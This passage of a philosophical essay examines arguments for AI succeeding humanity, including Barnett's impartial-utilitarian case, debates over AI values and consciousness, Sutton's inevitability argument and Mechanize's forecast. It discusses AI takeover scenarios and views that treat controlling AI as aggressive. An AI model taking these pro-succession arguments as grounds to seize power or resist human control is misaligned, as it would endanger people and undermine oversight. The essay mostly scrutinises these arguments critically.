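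*From Abstinence to Assistance* argues that antinatalism nevertheless supports procreative beneficence. An antinatalist who thought people would keep creating new lives regardless might then prefer artificial children, if they would suffer less than human ones. But that preference would hold only if choosing artificial children didn't increase the number of new lives. An antinatalist may consider five artificial beings with easier lives worse than one human child with a hard life, and Shiller's efficient machines could support five on the same resources.

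## The argument that an impartial ethics has no reason to prefer humans

Shiller's and Dietrich's arguments depend on machines being better than people, but a more modest argument needs only that nobody has shown AIs would be worse. If well-being counts the same whoever has it, anyone who prefers a human future to an AI one should be able to explain what the AI future would lack. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett considered the usual explanations and found them weak. He later co-founded an AI company, and in 2025 he argued that many effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) want to delay AI because they are attached to the human species, not for the utilitarian reasons they give.

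Barnett argues against the belief that an impartial concern for the distant future gives people an overwhelming reason to delay AI until it is safe. He doesn't recommend replacing humans with AI. He thinks human extinction would be a disaster for the people alive when it happened, and he supports useful work on aligning AI.

### The astronomical waste argument

That belief owes a lot to *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If civilisation spreads to the stars, it could support an enormous number of happy lives. A delay loses only the lives that people would have lived in the meantime, while a catastrophe that ends civilisation for good loses nearly all of them. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, starting a century late would lose one ten-millionth of the total. Using that century to reduce the risk of catastrophe by even one in a million would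 save ten times as much in expectation. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should above all minimise existential risk, the risk of losing the future in this way.

Barnett replies that this argument suits asteroids better than AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to build anything. AIs that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own, and the loss would be only the difference in value between their civilisation and ours. His argument runs roughly as follows:

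1. Total utilitarianism counts well-being equally, whoever has it.
2. AIs that replaced humans would create a civilisation.
3. So replacement is an astronomical loss only if that civilisation would contain much less well-being than a human one.
4. There is little evidence that it would.

He infers that people who still treat replacement as an astronomical loss either have evidence they haven't presented or favour the human species for its own sake.

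Some people deny that there would be a civilisation at all after an AI takeover. According to a commenter on Barnett's essay who broadly agrees with him, these people imagine a single system that is extremely good at achieving goals. They think humans use their intelligence to get joy, curiosity and friendship, but an intelligent machine could do without them. The commenter expects this picture to be wrong, but if it is right, a takeover would be much more like the asteroid than Barnett supposes.

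### What three moral views imply

Barnett considers three moral perspectives, which give different advice about aligning AI and about delaying it:

| Perspective | What matters most | Aligning AI | Delaying AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism about the long term | Filling the cosmos with happy beings | Unclear, plausibly neutral | Unclear, plausibly neutral if the aim is alignment |
| Species preservationism | The survival of the human species | Clearly valuable | Clearly valuable if AI poses any real risk to the species |
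| Concern for present people | The lives of people alive now or soon | Clearly valuable | Probably harmful if the chance of extinction is below 1 in 3 |

Barnett sympathises with total utilitarianism and with concern for present people. He rejects species preservationism as speciesist, and objects that it would justify delaying a cure for ageing by a hundred years to make extinction one percentage point less likely, even if billions of people died early as a result.

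The 1-in-3 figure comes from a model by the economist Chad Jones, and it depends on how much extra wealth improves well-being. If every doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount of well-being, a gamble with a 1-in-3 chance of extinction can be worth taking. If wealth can raise well-being only up to a limit, the acceptable risk is much smaller, even when AI makes people infinitely rich. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises, because people are then risking years of life to gain years of life. Barnett's threshold therefore needs either a generous assumption about how much wealth improves well-being or a large medical benefit.

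He has also done a rougher calculation, which assumes that AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone and that a ten-year pause would halve it. About 68 million people a year would die during the pause, or 680 million in all, which is 8.3% of the world's population. That is far more than the 1% the pause would save on average by reducing the risk, but the calculation also assumes that AI would have saved every one of those people, starting on the day the pause began. If AI would have saved only one in ten, the pause would lose 0.83% of the population, slightly less than it would save.

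Barnett answers that it's inconsistent to call the benefits speculative but not the dangers, since an AI powerful enough to exterminate humanity should also be powerful enough to transform medicine. This is a fair point about power, but an unaligned AI might be able to cure ageing and have no interest in doing so.

Barnett doubts that most people care much about the human species itself. He imagines a choice between two futures. In one, people live through a hundred years of utopia, then die painlessly, and sentient aliens take over. In the other, they live through two hellish years, then die in pain, and a new set of humans takes over. He expects most people to choose the utopia. They probably would, but they'd be choosing a century of happiness as well as a successor. A better test would offer the same century either way and ask people only who should come next.

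### Is it any different from having grandchildren?

Everyone now alive is going to die, and people with different values will inherit the world. Barnett thinks replacement by AIs has a lot in common with this. In his 2024 essay, he says that the death of all humans in an AI takeover would be a tragedy, but not a far worse one than the deaths of billions of people from ageing over several decades, which will happen anyway without radical life extension.

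This understates how much a takeover would harm people alive today. Someone who dies of old age has already had a long life, but a takeover would also kill six-year-olds, who would lose most of theirs. A person who cares only about people now alive, and has no attachment to the species, can still count those lost years as a harm.

The comparison works better for values. Rohin, a commenter who works on AI alignment, said it was "pretty wild" to expect AIs with unknown values to serve utilitarianism better than humans, some of whom are known utilitarians. Barnett asked whether he would say the same about the next generation of humans, whose values are also unknown. If Rohin trusted them because they would be human, Barnett argued, he seemed to think moral values are innate. If he trusted them because human values have changed slowly, he should remember that utilitarianism hardly existed as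 a cultural force 500 years ago.

Rohin replied that he would mind if future people believed that "the only glory is in war", but he thinks this is less likely than an AI having values foreign to him, because he shares much more background with future humans. His argument doesn't require values to be innate, since some values help almost any human culture survive but might be no use to a culture of AIs. Barnett objects that resemblance to present people is the wrong measure for a utilitarian. Genetically engineered humans, uploaded humans and a friendly alien species would all be less like us than our grandchildren will be, but it's far from obvious that they would make the world worse.

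Barnett is right that a utilitarian can't treat every change in values as a loss. But human generations overlap, so parents spend decades teaching their children and can object to what the children do with the world. And nobody doubts that their grandchildren will have experiences, whereas it is disputed whether AIs will.

### By-product or purpose

Much of the disagreement is about where the value in a long future would come from. Barnett expects aligned AIs to mainly serve ordinary consumption. People want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families, and very few want to fill the universe with happy beings. When people breed conscious creatures for a purpose, it is usually for food. Whether the AIs in an aligned future were conscious would then depend mostly on whether conscious AIs produced goods more cheaply than unconscious ones, and that would be much the same whoever was in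 charge.

Another commenter, Ryan, who works on AI safety, thinks almost all the value would come from people who set out to create it. Someone who designs minds to have wonderful lives will produce far more well-being with a computer than someone who uses it to run a business and happens to employ conscious software. Ryan imagines that people with 10% of the wealth want to do this while the rest compete for status. The status-seekers spend their money on land on Earth and the most impressive-looking stars, so the altruists can buy most of the computing power cheaply.

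Suppose there are 100 units of computing power, and each produces 1 unit of well-being when used for ordinary business or 1,000 when used to create good lives. If humans devote 10 units to good lives, the total is 10,090. If AIs devote a tenth of a unit, their total is about 200, a fiftieth as much. But if the AIs devote 20 units, their total is 20,080, about twice the human one. So Ryan's point makes it much more important who controls the future, but the case for humans still depends on showing that they would devote more to good lives than AIs would.

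Barnett also argues that motives don't matter to a utilitarian, who should count an AI's intense happiness in full even if the AI created it for selfish reasons. Ryan replies that selfish beings have little reason to create others, so ten billion selfish humans would not create most of the possible value. Barnett agrees about the humans but concludes that a small, rich human population might be worse by utilitarian standards than a huge population of poorer AIs.

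Ryan thinks humans would do better than unaligned AI because thoughtful people would come to agree with one another, and roughly with him, if they became much smarter and reflected for a very long time. He guesses that a future under other humans would have between a fifth and a twentieth of the value of one run on his own considered values, and that a future under unaligned AI would have between a twentieth and a hundredth. Barnett, who thinks there are no moral facts for reflection to discover, asks why Ryan would trust humans in particular to do his reflecting for him. Ryan supports his view with only "broad intuitions and some vague historical analysis," and his two ranges meet at a twentieth, so he has grounds for preferring humans but not for much confidence in that preference.

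### Known values and unknown ones

Rohin supports his preference for humans with a toy model. He supposes that someone with human moral concepts could have any of a million sets of values, one of which is utilitarianism. Humanity holds a thousand of them in equal measure, and utilitarianism is among them because we can observe utilitarians. An AI aligned with humanity therefore gives utilitarianism a weight of 1 in 1,000. An unaligned AI draws its values at random from the million. If it draws a thousand, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that utilitarianism is among them, in which case utilitarianism would get a weight of 1 in 1,000, so its expected weight is 1 in a million.

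Barnett disputes the random draw, which is the source of the thousandfold advantage. He thinks that creating lots of good experiences is a simple idea that many kinds of intelligent being would arrive at, especially if they were conscious themselves. If the AI has an even chance of being partly utilitarian, humanity's advantage falls from a thousandfold to twofold. If an AI that was partly utilitarian would also be three times as utilitarian as humanity, the AI has a 50% advantage instead.

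Barnett adds that humans set a low standard for promoting total well-being. Most people want to preserve wild habitats even when animals suffer in them, and would not turn a national park into data centres for happy AIs. No country forces its citizens to have children to increase total happiness. AIs without such scruples might produce more well-being.

Rohin replies that humans have utilitarian intuitions as well as anti-utilitarian ones, and that AIs might lack both, in which case they wouldn't be utilitarians. He thinks humans become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and he expects AIs to share fewer of these traits simply because they will be different. Barnett expects AIs to be at least able to model other beings' feelings. He also says that utilitarians seem to be more common among autistic people, who supposedly share others' feelings less, though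 he acknowledges that this is anecdotal. Even if it were well established, it would concern variation among humans, all of whom feel pleasure and pain.

### Cosmopolitan values as human values

Some of the people most worried about AI have no objection to alien successors, which is awkward for Barnett's claim that his opponents must either produce evidence or admit to speciesism. Nate Soares (2023) writes in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that he would count it as a win if strange artificial minds filled the future with their own sort of fun, but he expects AI to leave the universe desolate instead.

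Soares tells a story about humans who meet the horde of an Ant Queen. Its drones say they would love to murder the humans and lay eggs in their corpses. The humans are puzzled, because the queen is sentient and they assumed that all sentient beings respect one another. "No", the drones reply, "that's a you thing." A conscious being needn't care about anyone else's experiences, so an AI civilisation could be conscious and still destroy every other conscious being it met.

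In another of his stories, an AI that began by predicting text burns the Earth for fuel and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows. No two shows are alike, but the AI has no feelings and nobody is watching. He uses the story to argue, against people who take comfort in thinking a real AI's goals would be complicated, that complicated goals can be as worthless as simple ones.

Soares prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate and doesn't mind whether AIs agree. He also wants everyone, including aliens, to have ice cream they enjoy, and he thinks people wrongly assume that any intelligent mind will come to want this too. Concern for all sentient beings is broad, but it is still a value that humans happen to have, and developers would have to find a way to give it to an AI.

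He admits that he states this position without arguing for it. The stories show that a mind could lack cosmopolitan values, but they don't show that the AIs people build will lack them. Barnett's best answer is that developers train AIs largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is worth having, so the values of unaligned AIs should be similar to ours but not identical. He grants that an AI could learn the ideas without adopting the values, as a con man can understand kindness without being kind. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, accepts that AIs won't automatically have cosmopolitan values but disputes Soares's expectation that an AI would care so little about humans that it killed them all. He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

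### Children or corporations

In 2018 Christiano replied to people who are happy for AIs to do whatever they like with the universe. He suggested that they were thinking of AIs as children, and that it would be just as accurate to think of them as corporations. In his view they should picture an automated PepsiCo maximising some strange new kind of profit, rather than artificial offspring making strange new art among the stars.

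Barnett answers that an arbitrary goal can still bring satisfaction. To him, a person's wish for a luxury wristwatch seems no nobler than an AI's wish for a paperclip, and if both enjoy getting what they want, both enjoyments count. A civilisation of conscious paperclip-makers could be happy. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks silly goals make a life worthless. But any good PepsiCo does today is for the people who work there, own its shares or drink its products. An automated PepsiCo with no people would be valuable only if the software enjoyed the work.

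AI successors would not be much like children or corporations. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a 2023 essay drafted partly with GPT-4, points out that children share our biology and that parents can't make millions of copies of them. Corporations have no experiences of their own, and they operate under laws that a state can enforce, while nobody could hold an AI that had taken over the world accountable.

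Christiano doesn't reject AI successors on principle either. According to the same essay, he described simulating evolution until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, testing whether its members were nice, and letting them take over if they were. He thought this could be a reasonable fallback if aligning AI proved too hard. But he expected little from an AI that was unaligned by accident. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that failures of alignment make the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. If people were certain to fail as badly as possible, he thought the loss would be close to 100%, though the outcome would probably not be quite as bad as a barren Earth.

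### Which unaligned AIs?

Late in their exchange, Barnett and Rohin found that they meant different things by "unaligned AI". Rohin suspected that Barnett's unaligned AI might be one that people had aligned fairly successfully. Barnett meant an AI that doesn't share the preferences of its maker or user. He expects companies to keep training AIs to be helpful and considerate, with or without alignment researchers, because customers won't pay for anything else. Most employees are unaligned with their employers in this sense, but they are still polite and do their jobs.

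Barnett's definition is reasonable, but it doesn't fit the catastrophe he is discussing, because AIs that behaved like polite employees wouldn't exterminate humans. He wants to compare our civilisation with that of AIs that took over, so the question, as Ryan says, is what values an AI would have given that it had seized power.

Suppose 90% of the AIs companies might build are considerate and 10% are callous. A considerate AI has a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, perhaps by accident, and a callous one has a 50% chance. Callous AIs then account for 5 percentage points of the total risk and considerate ones for 0.9, so if humanity is wiped out, there is about an 85% chance that a callous AI did it. Barnett could therefore be right that most unaligned AIs would be decent, but wrong to expect the same of the ones that would replace us. A callous AI might still be happy, so this argument is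 more relevant to whether it would create good lives for others than to whether its own life would be good.

### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

If AIs have no experiences, a universe full of them is worth nothing to a utilitarian who cares about happiness. A utilitarian who cares about satisfying preferences might disagree, but would have to decide whether an unfeeling machine has preferences in the relevant sense. Barnett expects sophisticated AIs to be conscious whether or not anyone aligns them, and gives three reasons.

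Barnett's most concrete example is the octopus. Its last common ancestor with humans was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so if octopuses are conscious, consciousness has probably evolved more than once. Barnett adds that most scientific theories explain consciousness by how a mind handles information. For example, on *global workspace theory*, a mind is conscious of whatever it makes available to many of its parts at once, which a computer could also do. He also expects that training AIs to cope with a complicated world will put them under some of the same pressures that made animals conscious.

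Rohin thinks the octopus shows only that consciousness is common among intelligent beings that evolved. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain at the same time, and pain may have evolved to make that possible. AI training separates learning from acting. A program scores the AI's behaviour and then adjusts the AI, which never receives the score, so the AI has no obvious equivalent of pain. Rohin put the chance that something like this is right at about 20%, a number he called made up. His objection would be weaker for an AI that kept learning as it worked.

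An AI's behaviour doesn't settle whether it is sentient, because companies can decide how it behaves. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *Emotional Alignment*, imagine a sentient AI that screams in apparent agony whenever it feels joy. They think designers should build AIs that prompt emotional reactions appropriate to what the AIs are, but ask how anyone could follow this policy while experts disagree about which AIs are sentient. Anyone choosing a successor faces the same problem, because an AI civilisation could act cheerful and talkative even if none of its members were sentient.

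Someone who is unsure whether AIs would be conscious can still compare the two futures. Suppose a human civilisation is worth 1, and an AI civilisation is worth *V* if the AIs are conscious and nothing if they aren't. If there is a 70% chance that they are conscious, the AI civilisation's expected value is 0.7 × *V*. To match the human civilisation, *V* must be 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43.

| Chance that AIs are conscious | Value their civilisation needs, if they are |
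|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11 |
| 70% | 1.43 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 5% | 20 |

A total utilitarian would not find these numbers demanding. Barnett considers the 70% case and replies that AIs could easily produce more well-being from the same matter and energy. In the example about Earth's resources, the artificial population had eight times the total welfare of the human one, so its expected welfare would be higher as long as the chance that it was conscious was above 12.5%. Doubt about AI consciousness therefore can't justify preferring humans by itself unless the doubt is very strong.

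The sum also assumes that a human future contains only humans, which is unlikely if people learn to align AI. Suppose a human-run future has 1 unit of value from humans and, if AIs are conscious, 9 from AIs. With a 70% chance that AIs are conscious, its expected value is 1 + 6.3 = 7.3. To match that, a future of AIs alone would need to be worth 10.43 if they are conscious, only 4% more than the 10 that the human-run future would be worth in that case. If AIs aren't conscious, both futures lose most or all of their expected value.

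But consciousness isn't always pleasant. An AI that didn't care about suffering might build workers that felt pain if pain made them work better. If the chance of consciousness is still 70%, and a conscious AI civilisation has an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being equally bad, the AI civilisation's expected value is 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.2) × *V*, or 0.42 × *V*. *V* then has to be about 2.38 to match the human civilisation. A human future could also contain much suffering, as factory farms do now, and a full comparison would discount the human future in the same way.

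### Waiting to find out

People might learn more about AI consciousness before they have to decide whether to hand the universe to AIs. A commenter named Caleb on Barnett's essay argues that a total utilitarian should therefore support alignment, since humans who stay in control can hand it over later if that turns out to be best. Christiano prefers aligned AI for the same reason.

Suppose that a human civilisation is worth 1, and an AI civilisation is worth 2 if AIs are conscious and 0 if they aren't. If there is a 70% chance that AIs are conscious, handing over now has an expected value of 1.4, which is more than the value of keeping humans in charge forever. But if people could wait until they knew, and hand over only to conscious AIs, the expected value would be 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. So even someone who expects an AI civilisation to be better than a human one has a reason to wait.

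Ryan points out a weakness in this argument, which is that it depends on people being willing to act on what they find. If there were only a one-in-three chance that humanity would step aside for AIs it knew to be conscious, waiting would be worth about 1.23, less than handing over at once. The chance would have to be above 57% for waiting to be better. Barnett thinks humans would follow their own preferences, and that the argument for keeping options open assumes there is something great about those preferences. He adds that waiting is bad for people who will die in the meantime. That is a serious loss for people alive now, but a total utilitarian considering the next billion years would give it very little weight.

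Keeping humans in control might also wrong the AIs. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both building dangerous unaligned systems and mistreating the AIs. A higher chance that AIs are conscious strengthens the case for them as successors, but it also makes it worse to confine them or rewrite their desires while people decide what to do. One solution is not to build such AIs until people know how to treat them, which is an argument for the delay that Barnett opposes.

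### No proof of worse, no proof of equal

Barnett concludes that there are only weak reasons to think aligned AIs would serve utilitarian aims better than unaligned ones. He puts the chance that alignment work does harm by utilitarian standards at more than 30%, perhaps more than 40%. Rohin agrees that alignment work could plausibly do harm, but objects that Barnett uses this uncertainty to make readers unsympathetic to slowing AI down, and then says he is claiming only uncertainty when challenged.

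Barnett mostly defends the claim that nobody has shown AI futures would be worse. The claim that they would be as good needs evidence of its own. In 2025 he argued that people should suspend judgement, since an AI civilisation could turn out far better or far worse than a human one. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments, to show how arbitrary it is to assume that one group's values are best for everyone. The substitution is a fair test of that assumption, but we know that North Americans and other people are all conscious and feel pain, and nobody yet knows whether AIs are conscious or feel pain.

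A total utilitarian can't stop at suspended judgement anyway, because in Bostrom's argument a very slight difference is enough to justify delay. Barnett says that a reader who ended up 60% confident that unaligned AIs would be less utilitarian than humans would still agree with him. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an AI civilisation would be 20% worse than a human one and a 40% chance that it would be 20% better. On average it would be 4% worse, a gap that Barnett would regard as hardly worth arguing about. If a century's delay made replacement one percentage point less likely, the delay would save 0.04% of the future's value and lose one ten-millionth of it, which is 4,000 times less.

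He has two answers. One is that people should be very cautious about making hugely consequential decisions based on weak intuitions, and a 60% hunch about the minds of future AIs is certainly weak. The other is that he isn't only a utilitarian. He also cares about people who are alive now, and thinks the clear harm a delay would do to them outweighs a faint and doubtful benefit to the distant future. This is consistent if he gives each of his moral views a fixed share of influence over his decisions. If he instead weighted each view by how much is at stake according to that view, concern for the distant future would almost always prevail, and he would have to support the delay.

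## The argument that AI is humanity's offspring and the next stage of evolution

Some successionists welcome AIs as humanity's children. They expect people to make AIs, teach them and leave them the world, as parents have always done for their children, and they expect life to continue in a better material. A total utilitarian can welcome AI successors without any claim of kinship, since on that view a stranger's happiness counts as much as anyone else's. The offspring argument combines a claim about kinship, a forecast, and a claim about what matters in the universe. Someone could accept the forecast and find the other two claims absurd.

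### Mind children

Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) is the best-known version of this argument. Moravec pointed out that people inherit culture as well as genes from their ancestors, and that the cultural inheritance has grown much faster. A machine that learned everything humans know, and then improved on it, would have that cultural inheritance without the genes. He expected such machines to work for people for a time and then, like grown children, seek their own fortunes while humans, their aged parents, faded away. He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

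His point about inheritance applies better to today's AI than to the robots of 1988, because language models learn from human writing. But a being can learn a culture without carrying it on, just as Barnett's con man understands kindness but isn't kind.

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton says that people can call AIs their offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or say "they're not us" and be horrified. "It's our choice," he says, though he is puzzled that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice.

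If kinship with AIs is a choice, it can't be a reason to welcome succession. Someone who calls AIs our children because they welcome the takeover is reasoning in a circle if they then cite kinship as their reason for welcoming it. Adoption does create a family by decision, but it gives the parents duties to the child without giving the child a claim to other people's property.

Even real kinship between humans and AI wouldn't establish that AI should succeed humanity. Patel observes that the Nazis were human, and that people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be very worried about handing power to them.

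### What carries over from parenthood

Developers create an AI, as parents create a child, so they are partly responsible for how it turns out. They are arguably more responsible than parents, because they choose how to train the AI and can test it before they release it. Like parents, they can't foresee everything it will do, and if all goes well it will outlast them.

Parents have decades to teach a child, but an AI could be more capable than its makers on the day they switch it on. This is close to Patel's own worry that entities people don't fully understand could become so powerful so fast.

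AI succession also differs from ordinary inheritance, because a laboratory whose AI took over would be handing it a world that belongs to everyone, whereas parents leave their children their own savings. AIs that replaced humanity would also bring other people's families to an end, which one couple's children don't normally do. Finally, companies build AIs to sell their services, and few parents have children for that reason. This is one reason Christiano's comparison of AIs with corporations is hard to dismiss.

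Successionists have a good reply about the very long run. One commenter feels no more attached to a human civilisation 10,000 years from now than to an AI one, and expects neither to share present values. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations, and a descendant that remote may carry none of a particular ancestor's DNA, so shared genes can't be what makes distant descendants matter. But each generation will have brought up the next, and a person can want that chain to continue without having any feelings about the people 400 generations away. AIs could continue the chain only if people really did bring them up.

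### Raising AIs or controlling them

Sutton's view of AIs as descendants makes him suspicious of attempts to control them. Faggella's interview episode *Richard Sutton* introduces his position with the title "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". Sutton told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states. He thinks it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, and warns against feeling entitled to it because humans were here first. He would rather people focus on what they can control, such as their own goals and families.

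Patel accepts the comparison with children but draws a different lesson from it. He says parents should give their children good values, so that if the children gain power they will be honest and refuse to do harm, but shouldn't plan for their son to become president and their daughter to run Intel. Sutton asks whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel doubts it, but says parents can still give their kids a good education.

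Patel's argument is stronger, because raising a child involves a lot of control. Parents keep a toddler off the road whatever the toddler wants, and the police will arrest a grown child who attacks someone. People who try to align AI can reasonably say that they are raising it. Sutton's modesty about the future also applies to the people building AI, since creating a superintelligence would change everyone's future far more than asking a laboratory to wait would.

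### Danaher's artificial offspring

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, makes a narrower case, which concerns the good that artificial offspring could do for the people who create them. His argument has five steps:

1. The lives that continue after we die, which he calls the *collective afterlife*, are an important source of meaning in our own lives.
2. People have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to support whatever gives their lives value and meaning.
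3. So people have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological offspring to provide a collective afterlife that sustains meaning and value.
5. So people have reason to pursue the creation of artificial offspring.

This afterlife is secular and consists of human-like beings living here or elsewhere in the universe, in conditions roughly like ours. Danaher takes the idea from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who asks readers to suppose that they will live long, normal lives, but that a catastrophe will destroy all human life 30 days after they die. Scheffler expects this knowledge to ruin much of what they do. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer, for example, would know that hardly anyone would use it.

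The scientist might only be grieving for the friends and relatives who would die, so Scheffler also imagines that everyone becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, but there will never be another generation, and he still expects people to despair. Danaher infers that people care about the continuation of lives like theirs, not just about their own families. He thinks future beings need to resemble us in how they think and what they value, so Data, the android in *Star Trek*, would do as well as a human. The offspring don't need a childhood or a special bond with a parent, and Danaher wants them to be less vulnerable to disease and decay than we are.

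The infertility case doesn't prove this, because in it the species and its way of life end together. To separate them, suppose that everyone is infertile but robots like Data will carry on with medicine and music. This would comfort some people greatly and others very little. Danaher doesn't defend Scheffler's intuitions at length, and admits that readers who don't share them are unlikely to be persuaded by his own argument.

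One objection is that human values come from having human bodies. Danaher answers that wanting knowledge, making art and relieving suffering don't seem to require a biological body. This is plausible for mathematics, but a lot of art is about sex, birth, illness and death.

He also responds to doubts that the offspring would be sentient. Nobody can directly observe another person's experiences, so we infer them from behaviour and from analogy with ourselves. If artificial offspring behave as though they are sentient, he says, the possibility that they aren't should cause no more angst than the possibility that all future humans will be unconscious. But the analogy is much stronger for humans. A baby's brain is like its mother's and grew in the same way, whereas an AI may talk about pain because it learned from people who felt pain.

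The claim that artificial offspring would make an afterlife more likely also depends on how dangerous they are to create. Suppose that humans alone have a 90% chance of lasting another thousand years, and that artificial offspring would have a 70% chance. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one group survives is 1 − (0.1 × 0.3), or 97%. But if building the offspring reduces humanity's own chance to 60%, the combined chance is 1 − (0.4 × 0.3), or 88%. This is lower than the 90% chance for humans alone, so people who want a collective afterlife should not build them.

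Danaher allows that people could have both biological and artificial offspring, and he doesn't say that anyone is obliged to create the artificial kind. His conclusion therefore falls well short of saying that AI should replace humanity. His argument also gives no support to an AI with alien goals, because it applies only to offspring that share much of our outlook.

### Sutton's four steps

Whether or not AIs are our children, Sutton thinks they will take over. He gave Patel this argument:

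1. No government or organisation dominates the world, and humanity has no consensus about how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. Patel accepts all four steps and the conclusion, but disagrees with Sutton about how people should feel about succession and how much they should try to influence the result.

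Disagreement between governments makes it hard to stop AI, but governments can agree on one restriction without sharing a vision of the world. They agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, for example, while disagreeing about much else. A limit on AI would be harder to achieve because AI is far more useful than those chemicals, which had substitutes.

Sutton predicts that researchers will come to understand intelligence, but his forecast doesn't depend on it. Developers already train capable AIs without knowing much about how they work, and could reach superintelligence the same way. But this would undermine one of his reasons for celebrating. He tells Patel that humanity is entering an "age of design", in which it creates intelligence that it understands, whereas parents produce intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works. A superintelligence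 that nobody understood would be like a child in this respect, but more dangerous.

The claim that AI can surpass humans is hard to dispute. Patel gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that could beat any human player but would lose every game to its successor, AlphaZero. The writer David Shapiro, who used to be a successionist but now rejects the view, also accepts this step. Shapiro (2026) writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that no law of physics makes the human form the pinnacle of intelligence.

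The weakest step in the argument is from intelligence to power. The most intelligent people seldom run countries. Comparing species helps Sutton more, since humans have far more power than chimpanzees, but chimpanzees didn't build humans or choose what humans would want. Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. On that definition, whether a superintelligence takes power depends on its goals, and one whose goal was to keep humans in charge would be very good at doing so.

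Competition is a better argument for this step. If a company or an army that lets AI make its decisions can beat one that waits for human approval, people may hand over power even to AIs that never sought it. This is a serious reason to expect a handover, but it doesn't make one certain. Even if each of Sutton's four steps were 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all of them hold would be about 66%.

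None of the steps in Sutton's argument implies that humans will die out. A world run by augmented humans would satisfy his conclusion, and many people would consider it a human future.

### Is the future of AI already written?

Matthew Barnett and the other founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, made a related forecast. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water will still reach the valley floor. The founders predict AIs that can do every job. They don't predict a world without people, but a handover would be much easier if AIs did every job.

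Barnett and colleagues' evidence is that different people keep inventing the same things. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a standing army, as the Spanish did. They infer from these cases that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society will find when it is ready.

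Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies with cases in which societies were ready for a technology but did not pursue it. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but not on carts. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Delays that long matter to the people living through them. But AI companies watch their rivals closely, whereas the Aztecs had no neighbour threatening to conquer them with wheeled vehicles.

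Barnett and colleagues make their claim most strongly for technologies that give a quick and overwhelming advantage. They say Americans could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, but nothing could substitute for nuclear weapons. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption and failed within five years. The world appears to have refused human cloning, but a single generation of restraint proves little because cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

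Drago calls this unfalsifiable, because if people do without a technology, one can always say it wasn't decisive. He goes too far, since one could estimate a technology's advantage in advance and then see whether people adopt it. But Barnett and colleagues are classifying cases whose outcomes they already know, which makes it easy to find a pattern.

Drago's best example is renewable energy, which was too expensive for a long time and which governments and investors supported until it could compete with coal. This shows that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, which matters if they can develop defences against dangerous AI before the dangerous AI itself. But renewables spread by becoming cheap, so the example doesn't show that people can give up something much better than every alternative.

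Drago hopes that AI that helps workers could compete with AI that replaces them. Barnett and colleagues respond that someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They are probably right about work like this. They are less clearly right about jobs in which people want a human to make the decision, such as judging a criminal trial or governing a country, and those jobs matter most for a handover.

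### From "will happen" to "should be welcomed"

Three of Elon Musk's posts show the difference between making a forecast and welcoming it. Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes one from 2014, in which he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence and added, "Unfortunately, that is increasingly probable." In April 2025 he repeated the forecast without the regret. By October 2026 he was calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars a great success for such a bootloader. Becoming more certain of the outcome doesn't explain why he came to see it as good.

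Barnett and colleagues recognize that they need a separate argument and give one. They expect full automation to bring enormous wealth, cures that greatly extend people's lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. These are good reasons to want automation, and they would be just as good if it were easy to avoid.

Inevitability also gives nobody a reason to help. If other people will build the technology anyway, a company changes little by refusing or by joining in. Yet Mechanize ends its essay by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks that people who really believed in inevitability wouldn't need to recruit, and compares Mechanize to Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to start one. The invitation is consistent if the technology is certain to arrive but the date isn't fixed. In that case, critics can also try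 to delay it.

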